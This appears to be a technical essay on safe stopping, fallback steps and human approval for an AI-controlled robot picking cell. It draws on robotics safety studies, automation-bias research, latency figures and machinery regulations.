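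**A part held by suction** can fall long after the arm has stopped. Suppose the cell used suction cups with a total area of 30 cm² and a pressure 60 kPa below that of the surrounding air. They could hold 180 N, and the casting weighs 98 N. If the pump loses power and the pressure difference shrinks by 1 kPa per second, the casting falls after about 27 s. That is enough time to set it down, but the cups could not hold it until the next shift. From a height of 1 m, it would hit the floor with about 98 J, nearly 20 times the energy it has when the arm moves at full speed. A tank that stores vacuum and a valve that closes when the pump stops would delay the fall, but a mechanical catch under the casting is better.

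**A half-finished weld or pour** can continue after the arm stops. If a welding arm stops with the arc still burning, the arc can melt a hole in the part, so the fallback has to switch off the arc as well. The half-welded part can then wait, as long as nobody mistakes it for a finished one. If an arm stops with a ladle tilted and pouring 0.5 kg of molten metal per second, another 3 kg flows out in the 6 s an attentive operator needs to answer. The safe state for a pour is an upright ladle over a place where a spill would do no harm, and the arm needs power to get there. This state is only temporary, because the metal will eventually solidify in the ladle.

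**Two arms that share a load** have to stop together. Suppose they carry a long beam at 1.0 m/s and both slow at a constant rate, one stopping in 0.24 s and the other in 0.40 s. The first travels 12 cm and the second 20 cm. The 8 cm difference bends the beam, tears it out of a gripper or overloads a joint. Cutting power to both arms simultaneously does not solve this, because no two sets of brakes are identical. A coordinated category 1 or 2 stop is better, with a category 0 stop as backup if coordination fails.

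### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The problem is worse for a walking humanoid, because it needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that a category 0 stop can do more harm than the hazard that triggered it, since a humanoid without power can neither catch itself nor lower itself gently. Its author, Nathan Bivans, works for FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems and so has a commercial interest in more elaborate ones, but the physics is sound. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives an average humanoid height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 450 J, about 90 times the energy of the picking cell's casting at full speed.

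The safe state for a humanoid is probably sitting, kneeling or lying down, and the robot has to move into that position under control. A sudden power failure could still make it fall, so people still have to stay out of the area it could fall into.

Existing standards do not properly cover these machines. ISO members proposing a new one pointed out that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers legged robots and those that balance on wheels.

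ISO 25785-1 is unfinished, and in June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 30.20, at which a committee reviews a draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says work began in July 2025 and is expected to take three years, so publication before mid-2028 would be ahead of schedule. European standards bodies began a parallel adoption in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The draft excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal, so it won't settle what a humanoid carrying such a load should do. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace.

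An IEEE study group of over 60 people wrote *A Pathway Study*, which calls stability the critical bottleneck. According to The Robot Report, the group recommends a common classification of humanoids, measurable criteria and tests for stability, and guidelines for how people and humanoids interact. The stability work should include how a robot behaves when it falls. Prather and Keller suggest that ASTM, a standards body, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather presents the study as a roadmap, not a standard, so a manufacturer can't certify a robot against it.

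China may move faster. Its industry ministry is consulting until 9 December 2026 on plans for several mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*).

### Slowing down, backing up and setting the load down

A control system has several options between carrying on and cutting the power. It can slow the arm, hold it in position, move it back along the path it just travelled, set the load down, or follow a stopping path it has already checked.

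Slowing down is often the best first response because it keeps the other options open. At a quarter of the speed, the arm has a sixteenth of the energy and stops in a sixteenth of the distance. Slowing down works best when it starts early. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compared two safety filters on a real Franka arm. The filter that predicted the arm's motion began correcting it 0.9 to 2.1 s before the closest approach to an obstacle. The filter that used only the current distance acted about 0.1 s before and braked hard. Neither let the arm collide, but hard braking is more likely to shake a casting loose.

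If the safe state is to hold position, the engineer has to choose how firmly the arm should hold. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) describes a controller for VLA models in tasks that involve contact. If a proposal is missing, late or inconsistent with the scene, the controller makes the arm softer, damps its movements more strongly and pauses the task until valid input returns. A separate monitor of forces and torques can slow the arm, hold it, back it away or stop it. Softness protects whatever the arm is touching, but a soft arm can sag. A 10 kg casting would pull an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m down by about 10 cm unless the controller compensates for the weight.

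Backing up helps because the arm was recently in the same place without a collision. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability to existing VLA models. A separate network predicts the risk of a collision or a dropped object. While the risk is low, the system occasionally saves the joint positions. When the risk rises, it plans a collision-checked path back to a saved position, and the VLA model generates a new movement from there.

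Lou and colleagues tested this in simulation with the VLA model π0. The hazard columns give the share of runs with at least one hazard of that type. Body hazards include collisions and a jammed arm, and object hazards include dropping or knocking over an object.

| Response | Task success | Body hazard | Object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| Ask for a new movement from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
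| Stop when the SAFE detector raises an alarm | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| Backtrack when the SAFE detector raises an alarm | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Asking again without moving helped much less against body hazards, probably because a new plan alone doesn't free an arm that is already wedged. Stopping prevented about as many body hazards as backing up did, so the main benefit of backing up is that the robot can continue its task. When Lou and colleagues made the robot stop at every alarm from SafeLoop's own predictor, it almost never finished a task. This suggests that the predictor raises many alarms and that a false alarm disrupts the task little when the robot backs up instead. On real robots, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% across three tasks.

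The picking cell could not use SafeLoop as it is. The system decides only about once a second, and the arm can travel a metre in that time. The network predicted a low risk at each saved position, but that does not prove the position is safe. Returning to a saved position can't undo a dropped casting, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same input may repeat its mistake. Someone may also have stepped into the path behind the arm, so a sensor needs to check the path before the arm retreats.

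Setting the load down removes the danger that it will fall, so the robot can wait longer. But this requires another movement, which could cause a collision, and a free, stable surface within reach. For the picking cell, the builder could reserve two or three empty trays and verify the paths to them in advance.

### Fail-safe trajectories

The picking cell's monitor appends a braking movement to each proposal and checks the two together. The main work on this method for robot arms comes from the Technical University of Munich. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, combined it with an AI controller that had learned by trial and error. The AI chose a new target for the joints every 200 ms, while the safety check ran every 4 ms:

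1. The system plans one short step towards the AI's target, followed by a complete stop along the same path. The stop is the fail-safe trajectory.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy until it stands still.
3. It calculates all the space a person could reach in that time, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm carries out the step, and the new stop replaces the old one in memory.
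5. If they overlap, the arm carries out the stop from the previous check.

As in the picking cell, an arm that starts with a safe way to stop always has one. The safety proof assumes that a standstill is safe, that the system can measure the person's position within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned movement exactly. Extensions of the method allow for a limited deviation from the planned movement.

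Checking often lets the arm work closer to obstacles. At ten checks per second, the picking cell's arm has to allow for 10 cm of travel before it starts to brake. At 250 checks per second, even two full steps add less than 1 cm, so the arm could approach the post to about 21 cm at full speed instead of 30 cm.

Thumm and Althoff tested the method only in simulation, using recorded movements of a real person. In runs with random targets, the AI controller caused a dangerous collision about 20% of the time without the check and never with it, and it reached the target in about 65% of runs either way. When the person stood in the direct path, the controller without the check still collided in about 25% of runs late in training and never learned to reach the target. With the check, it learned to go around the person, perhaps because collisions no longer ended its training runs early.

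In about 10% of the runs with random targets, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff count these as safe collisions, which is reasonable for an empty arm. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the more general requirement that the robot must be able to reach an invariably safe state, one that stays safe indefinitely, from every state. If a builder defines standstill as the safe state for an arm holding a tilted ladle, metal will still pour out after the arm stops, even though the mathematics is correct.

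Stopping before any possible contact also greatly reduces working time when people are close. Thumm and colleagues' later system, SARA shield, instead slows the arm enough to keep the energy of a possible contact below the injury limit. It also checks whether the arm could clamp the person, and allows more energy if it could not. Thumm and colleagues recorded the movements of six people doing assembly and stacking tasks in the arm's workspace, then used the recordings to simulate several safety methods. They measured how far the arm got along its path compared with an arm that had no protection.

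| Safety method | Progress |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person enters a fixed zone | 6.8% |
| Always limit the speed to 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The arm stood still during the recordings, so the people could not react to it. The results were similar on a real arm that moved while a person worked, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment. In clamping tests with a force gauge, no impact exceeded its limit. But SARA shield limits only the initial impact, so the test robot used a separate force sensor to end the steady squeeze that followed, reacting within 100 ms.

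Calculating the stop during operation can also save time, without allowing the robot to touch people. Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, had 27 volunteers walk in and out of a Franka arm's workspace while the system continually calculated the shortest stop that the joints' torque limits allowed. Total task time improved by 60.7% compared with fixed safety zones that always assume the longest stop. For computers too slow to do this, *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes a method in which engineers precompute sets of possible trajectories for each joint and the robot combines them as it works.

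Where the arm stops also matters when an AI model controls it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety system should brake the arm along the model's intended path rather than push it aside. A model trained on demonstrations may propose worse actions if a safety filter pushes the arm into a position unlike those in the demonstrations. On a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, braking along the path gave 80% task success, compared with 43% for a filter that steered the arm away. Across all the real-robot tests, the arm broke the safety limits 56% of the time without protection and never with path braking, while success was about 80% either way. One of the models tested was a VLA model.

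Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving obstacles, which usually get out of the way, but the post in the picking cell is fixed. If both models steer the arm into the post, braking along the path prevents the collision but leaves the arm facing it. The models then receive the same images and probably make the same proposals, so the cell needs another step, such as a retreat.

### A fallback order for the picking cell

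The following order assumes a gripper that stays closed without power and a laser scanner that does not depend on the models' cameras. The backup controller carries out the first four steps. The safety controller can trigger either of the last two at any time.

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Slow to 0.25 m/s on the last verified path | The models disagree, but the monitor predicts no danger |
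| 2. Follow the stored stopping path to a category 2 stop with monitored standstill | No proposed route passes the monitor's check in time, or the next movement would have no verified stop after it |
| 3. Back up a short way, slowly | The arm is pressing on something or blocking a moving part, and the scanner shows that the path behind it is clear |
| 4. Set the casting down on a reserved tray | The wait may be long or the grip is doubtful, and the path to the tray is clear |
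| 5. Category 1 stop | Someone opens the gate, or the arm exceeds its speed limit |
| 6. Category 0 stop | The arm moves during monitored standstill, or does not slow down as planned in a category 1 stop |

At the post, step 1 may be all the cell needs. When the comparator reports the disagreement, the casting is 0.4 m from the post. Slowing to 0.25 m/s takes 0.3 s and 19 cm. The arm can then continue for about 0.7 s before it has to brake, so the monitor has about a second in total to check the left-hand route and commit to it. If it finds no clear route, the arm stops about 2.5 cm from the post. That is too small a margin if the map of the cell is slightly wrong, so a cautious builder would start step 2 earlier.

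Some faults make step 1 pointless. If a camera has frozen, for example, new proposals will be no better than the old ones, so the cell should go directly to step 2. The robot can still back up because doing so relies on the measured joint positions and the scanner, not on the cameras. If the robot is over the conveyor, step 2 must also stop the belt.

The order of the steps depends on the equipment. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, steps 5 and 6 can drop the casting, and rearranging the earlier steps doesn't prevent that when someone presses the emergency stop. The builder would have to fit a gripper that holds without power, or keep people and anything breakable out from under the load.

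## What an operator's approval can and cannot add

Once the picking cell's arm has stopped in a safe state, a person may have to decide what it does next. Operator approval means explicit permission for one proposed movement. A console usually has other controls, and it matters what happens if the operator uses none of them.

| Action | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
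| Approve | Permits one proposed movement | The arm stays still |
| Choose | Picks model A's or model B's proposal | The arm stays still |
| Command | Enters a new movement, such as a path to a tray | The arm stays still |
| Reset | Confirms that the cause of a stop is gone | The stop remains in force |
| Restart | Starts automatic operation again | The arm stays still, even after a reset |
| Veto | Blocks a movement that will otherwise go ahead | The arm moves |

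If a console only lets the operator choose between A and B, the operator has no good option when both proposals are bad. In the ImageNet test, both classifiers were wrong in 41% of the disagreements, so a forced choice would have been wrong at least that often. Letting the operator enter a new command avoids this problem but can introduce a new mistake, so the monitor should check that command like any other movement.

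An approval should also expire. An attentive operator needs 6 s to answer, and in that time each model computes another 60 proposals and the casting may roll over. The control system therefore has to store the exact movement the operator saw and check it against the current scene before carrying it out.

Approval doesn't have to cover a whole movement. *PACT-WAM* (2026) describes a robot system, unrelated to the PACT rule, in which a language model checks previews of each proposal and answers "approve", "reject" or "unknown". The robot waits for the answer, carries out only the approved part and plans again. This review raised average success on one set of simulated tasks from 98.6% to 99.5%. A human operator could use the same three answers, and "unknown" would let the operator avoid guessing.

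### Why silence is not approval

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. An operator with a veto is on the loop. This arrangement suits movements whose worst outcome is minor. For example, a robot could put a doubtful casting on the reject tray unless the operator objects within five seconds.

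Counting an operator's silence as approval does not suit movements that could injure someone. A silent operator may agree with the proposal, but may also have left the console, be busy with another robot or be looking at a frozen screen. The control system can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the cell sends 50 requests per shift, one proposal in 20 is unsafe, and the operator overlooks 2% of the requests. Counting silence as approval would then lead to an unsafe movement about once every 20 shifts from missed requests alone, while counting it as refusal would cause about one unnecessary wait per shift.

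A veto sent over a broken connection never arrives, so losing the connection has the same effect as having no operator. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that the loss of a power supply or network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. The safe rule is for the robot not to move without an answer. PACT likewise withholds the proposed action when Jin and colleagues' checks return HOLD, CONFIRM or FALLBACK.

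### The argument for asking a person

An arm that is waiting in a safe state can't become safer by moving, so approval adds no safety compared with leaving it there. It can only make the return to work safer than it would be if the system picked a proposal by itself. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. The operator has relevant information that the models lack.
2. The operator has the time and attention to use it.
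3. The operator judges better than the models on the cases that lead to a request.
4. The displayed proposals do not sway the operator.

All four can fail, and they can fail for the same request.

### Information the models lack

A request to an operator may contain very little information. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a remote supervisor hears a beep, looks at a still image of a tote and clicks "Empty", and the robot moves on to the next tote. A second monitor shows live video, and one person can handle 20 or more robots. The company is describing its own product, but the task is realistic. The supervisor's main advantage is that they understand the same image better than the robot does.

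That advantage disappears when the image is wrong. If a camera has frozen, the operator may approve a movement for a scene that no longer exists. The operator needs a separate camera with a running clock in the picture, or a direct view through the fence. Someone near the cell may also know things that no camera shows, for instance that the castings arrived oily that morning.

Operator approval can catch only errors that lead to a request. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the automation did not flag. When both models propose the same bad grip, the comparator sends no request, so even a careful operator who only answers requests would not prevent the error. In the earlier example, this happened on up to one casting in 500.

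### Attention and too many alarms

When an arm is stationary, the operator has time to decide what to do but may not be paying attention to it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected. Each person completed one ten-minute session without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules, and one with alerts from a trained model. The fixed rules raised an alert when, for example, the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 s. The trained model raised one mainly when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person could probably help.

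| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives about nine unhelpful alerts per session with the fixed rules and four with the trained model, while helpful alerts fell only from eight to seven. Participants said alerts helped most while they were busy with the photographs. But they did not trust the robot significantly more with the better-timed alerts, or rate those alerts as more useful.

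Ten minutes is too short to show habituation, in which people stop reacting to an alarm because it is usually false. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using automation. In the picking cell, a habit of approving everything is at least as worrying. If one proposal in 20 is unsafe, an operator who approves every request without looking is right 95% of the time, and the cell keeps running. The operator and the manager may not notice the problem until the first accident.

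The cell should therefore ask for approval only when a person's answer can help. If the monitor finds a clear route around the post, it can commit to that route without asking. If a camera has frozen, the cell needs a technician, and asking the operator to choose between two useless proposals only adds an unhelpful request.

### Judgement on the hard cases

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether people judge better than a robot. In the study, 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced) watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each system by setting a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened, and the simulation then continued to show how much area the robot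 would cover.

Experienced and intermediate operators achieved significantly more coverage than the robot alone, but novices did not. Novices also intervened earlier, while the others gave the robot more time to free itself. In one tunnel system, the robot did better without human help. It took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few people corrected this mistake, which was hard to spot because the robot kept moving.

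Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, intermediates 4.2 and experienced operators 6.8, so a supervisor who picks the most confident person for the console may choose a novice.

These results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. Only five people were experienced, and the degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated each person's four runs as independent. The task also required people to notice trouble and invent a solution, which is probably harder than judging a path on a screen, so novices might do better in the picking cell.

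A person can also get a simple question wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a driverless Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, a worse outcome than if it had kept waiting. There was no crash, and the report gives no probable cause.

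Inputs that mislead an AI model often mislead people too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. When an AI system and one person disagreed, they checked how a second person, who had seen neither answer, had judged the same case. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, which is no better than chance. People and models can thus make common-cause errors, and the inputs on which two robot models disagree may be the ones that cause them.

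Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves the operator with the cases it can't handle while removing the routine practice that would keep the operator skilled. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists her paper among works on how automation erodes people's ability to catch what a machine misses, and Berger and colleagues cite Bainbridge alongside research from 2025 when they warn of deskilling. An operator who answers a few requests per shift may not plan a grip for months. The two studies of robot supervision were far too short to measure the resulting loss of skill. Having operators pick a few castings under manual control every shift would be an easy precaution, though its benefit is a guess.

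### The influence of a displayed proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) is the classic review. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues cite it in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) for the observation that people often trust automation blindly instead of actively searching for information.

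Rosbach and colleagues measured the effect in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their overall performance, but the experts abandoned correct first estimates after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

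Two conflicting proposals may influence an operator less than a single recommendation. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on questions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. Strong agreement among the advisers led people to rely on them too much, while a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people. So if a builder adds a third model to the picking cell, the console should still show the outvoted proposal. The experiment used prediction tasks with no physical danger, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a factory.

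### A request that an operator can judge

When the robot stops at the post, a good request to the operator would start with a live view from a camera that the models do not use. The view would show both paths as bands as wide as the casting, because a thin line through the casting's centre can look clear even when the casting's edge would hit something. A short text would explain that the robot stopped because the models chose different sides of the post. Each path would be labelled with its smallest predicted clearance, which is 8 cm for both in this case. The operator could then press "left", "right", "neither" or "cannot tell".

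The clearance figures depend on the monitor's map of the cell, so the screen should also outline every object on that map. The operator can then look for objects missing from the map, which the monitor can't do. If someone has left a ladder in the cell and it has no outline, the operator knows that the 8 cm clearance was calculated without the ladder and can reject both paths.

Showing the operator more text would not necessarily help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A path drawn on a picture meets that condition when the operator is checking for a collision, but not when the problem is an oily casting. A close-up of the surface would be more useful then, though the operator's honest answer may be "cannot tell."

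Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. If "approve" needs one click and "neither" opens a form, the console encourages approval. The operator can fill in the form later, when the arm is no longer waiting for a decision.

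### Hidden preferences, second views and planted tests

A console can also hide which proposal the system ranks highest. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI help, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the AI's evidence without seeing a recommendation showed no significant shift. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

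People who explored the evidence with the recommendation hidden needed 48.5 s per decision, compared with 28.9 s for those who saw only a recommendation. Greater knowledge of the task did not protect people from the shift, whereas more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied less on the AI. The studies' tasks and measures differ too much to settle whether experience helps, so a builder should not count on it alone.

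The picking cell's console can easily hide the preference by leaving out confidence scores, drawing both paths in the same colour, and not revealing which model is primary. In a stricter design, the operator states which sides of the post are clear before the console draws any path. According to *AI Watchdog*, making people commit to an answer first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three measures of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

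Another option is for a person and an AI to judge each case separately. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure that does this and has a second person decide when the two disagree. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

That gain does not carry over directly to safety. The procedure did better because it accepted correct AI answers more often, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than a single person advised by the AI. For a robot, rejecting a good path delays work by a few seconds, while accepting a bad one can break a casting or injure someone. Where a wrong approval could cause serious harm, it is better to require two people to approve separately and to treat any refusal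 as final.

Two operators still share some errors. Suppose half of the bad proposals are obvious and no operator approves them, while each operator independently approves 40% of the other half. A single operator then approves 20% of all bad proposals. Two operators both approve 8%, not the 4% that multiplying 20% by 20% suggests, because their errors fall on the same hard proposals, just as two models' errors fall on the same hard inputs.

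A manager can check whether operators really look at proposals by planting test requests that contain a known bad proposal. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. An operator who misses 20% of bad proposals has an 11% chance of passing ten tests without a mistake. To show with 95% confidence that an operator catches at least 90% of bad proposals, the manager needs 29 correct rejections in a row. The task controller must discard a planted movement even if the operator approves it, and tests should never delay a real request. It is still unclear whether such tests keep robot operators alert, and too many would add to the alarm load.

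### Reset, restart and one point of control

Someone who enters the cell to fix the cause of a stop faces a different danger, which is that the robot may restart. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* describes the death of Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, at an Alabama factory in 2016. Elsea was troubleshooting a sensor fault inside a robot cell when a machine started and a robot arm struck her. Nobody in the cell had followed lockout, the procedure for disconnecting a machine's energy and securing it so that it can't be switched on. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, three co-workers had entered the cell with her before the robot "restarted abruptly". AI models played no part in the accident, but a disagreement between models gives people another reason to enter a cell where the arm seems idle.

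After a stop that needs someone to enter the picking cell, a safe return to work has five steps:

1. A worker locks out the energy supply, then removes the cause, for example by wiping oil off a casting or replacing a camera.
2. Everyone leaves, and the operator checks that the cell is empty and the gate is closed.
3. The operator resets the stop. The arm does not move.
4. The models compute new proposals from fresh images, and all earlier approvals lapse.
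5. The operator gives a separate start command.

Reset and start need separate actions because the operator uses one to confirm that the cause of the stop has gone and the other to make the arm move. If one button does both, a person who only wants to clear an error message can set the arm in motion. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that releasing an emergency stop button only permit a restart, not cause one. After any stop, restarting normally takes a deliberate action on a control meant for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard, so the picking cell can resume after a brief disagreement at the post if nobody has entered and the monitor has verified a route.

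The operator must also be able to see that nobody is in danger. Omron's *Let’s Get Practical* quotes a safety standard that calls for a "clear and unobstructed view" of the safeguarded space from the start and reset controls. A remote operator with one camera may have a blind spot behind the conveyor. The Machinery Regulation accepts instead a system that blocks starting while someone is in the danger zone. If neither a full view nor such a system is possible, it requires a warning signal and enough time for people to leave or prevent the start. People may not expect movements a robot rarely makes, according to OSHA's technical manual, so warnings are particularly useful for recovery movements.

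Only one control position should be able to start or move the arm at any time. Otherwise, the operator at the console might approve a path while a technician is moving the arm with a handheld control. The Machinery Regulation requires the use of one control position to block the others, except for stop controls. The technician should therefore take control before entering the robot's work area and give it back after leaving. Every stop button should work throughout.

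### Why approval must not override the safety controller

The arm should move only if the operator has approved the movement, the monitor has verified it and the safety controller permits it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with similar conditions, which supports patients during breast X-rays. It moves only with a verified posture, a ready system and the radiographer's approval, and independent emergency stops can still disable its motors. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from premature actions, poor timing and misread system states, so they added requirements that make safety depend less on a person's timing or interpretation.

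Human error rates are also far too high for a safety function. If an operator gives 50 approvals in an eight-hour shift and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, the operator gives one dangerous approval every 160 hours. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, a rate 6,250 times lower. The operator may also lack information that the safety controller receives, such as a scanner signal showing a person behind the conveyor.

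The Machinery Regulation requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform the safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor gives orders. That clause doesn't cover the picking cell's arm, because the arm is fixed, but the same reasoning applies.

The safety controller sometimes stops the arm unnecessarily, for example because dust has settled on the scanner. The operator will be tempted to approve the movement, and may well be right that nobody is there, but the remedy is to clean the scanner. If a technician has to move the arm before then, the cell needs a separate mode that limits the arm to a low speed and stops it as soon as the technician lets go of the control.

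## How operator latency compares with the robot's motion

The picking cell's operator takes 6 s to answer a request, 15 times as long as the arm needs to brake from full speed. That is already a good time, and it applies only if the operator is sitting at the console, has no other request to deal with and understands the picture straight away.

### The parts of operator latency

Operator latency runs from the request for approval until the answer takes effect on the robot. Detecting the problem comes before the request, but the arm may be moving during that time too, so a fair comparison includes it:

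total delay = detection + transmission both ways + waiting for a free operator + noticing + understanding + deciding + the robot's response

**Detection** takes 0.2 s in the picking cell, which is the comparator's persistence time. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) measured 0.251 s for laser scanners and their software to detect a person and alert a real robot at NIST, the US standards institute. They had not tried to make the connections fast, and said a real application would need shorter times.

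**Transmission** delay figures come mainly from self-driving vehicle companies, which employ people to advise the vehicles remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven US companies that the senator's staff questioned in 2026. The average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 ms, with worst cases of 333 ms at Zoox and 500 ms at May Mobility. At Motional, information took 300 ms to reach the person and 80 ms to return, probably because video takes longer to send than a short command. An operator on the factory's own network should have a shorter delay than any of these.

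How long a robot waits for a free operator depends on how many robots share one person. Waymo told the senator that it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for over 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Its reply is in the collection that opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

Companies usually time **noticing, understanding and deciding** together, so separate figures are rare. In its letter, Waymo puts the average for the whole exchange, including transmission, at "a matter of seconds". Interventions can take far longer. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites an earlier study of remote driving in which the average intervention lasted 161 s, but warns against generalising from one study. In the picking cell, the equivalent would be an operator moving the arm out of trouble by hand instead of choosing a path on a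 screen.

In Szabo and colleagues' tests, the robot began braking 0.113 s after the stop signal. Software can delay movement by much longer than its computing time. In Maniformer's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), some filters that smooth a person's commands took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made the robot's movement lag by more than 200 ms. Engineers should therefore measure the time from the command to the actual movement.

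### Six seconds in a warehouse

The best industrial figures for complete answers come from a vendor, Plus One Robotics. *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* reports that the company's remote supervisors respond in 2 to 5 s and resolve more than 98% of the problems they receive. Each intervention stops the robot for 5 to 10 s, so the robot probably spends several seconds of the stop on something other than waiting for the person's answer, such as restarting. The company's chief executive told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that interventions usually take about 6 s and are "not going to get much shorter".

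Plus One sells this service, so it has a reason to publish its better numbers. The supervisor's task is also unusually easy, because the parcel robot has already stopped and only needs to be told which parcel to pick next. A wrong choice may send a parcel to the wrong place, but nobody is in imminent danger while the supervisor thinks. The figures support the picking cell's 6 s for a simple choice at standstill, but they don't show that a person could judge an approaching collision in that time.

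The remaining problems, up to 2%, may need someone to walk to the robot. If the picking cell sent 50 requests per shift with the same success rate, this would happen up to once a shift, and the robot would wait minutes.

### Steering, approving and stepping in late

Network delay does much more harm when a person steers a robot than when a person approves a movement. In Maniformer's experiment, operators moved a simulated gripper to randomly placed 2 cm targets. This took about 13 s on average with no added delay, 26 s with 200 ms added and about 62 s with 800 ms added. Each extra 100 ms of delay added about 6 s, because operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and corrected themselves. There were only ten trials per condition, but the effect is large. Once the total delay was below about 100 ms, reducing it further helped little.

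An approval request and its answer each cross the network only once, so an extra 0.2 s of delay each way lengthens a 6 s response to 6.4 s. This hardly matters if the arm is standing still. A remote operator should therefore choose between ready-made paths wherever possible and leave steering to someone near the cell.

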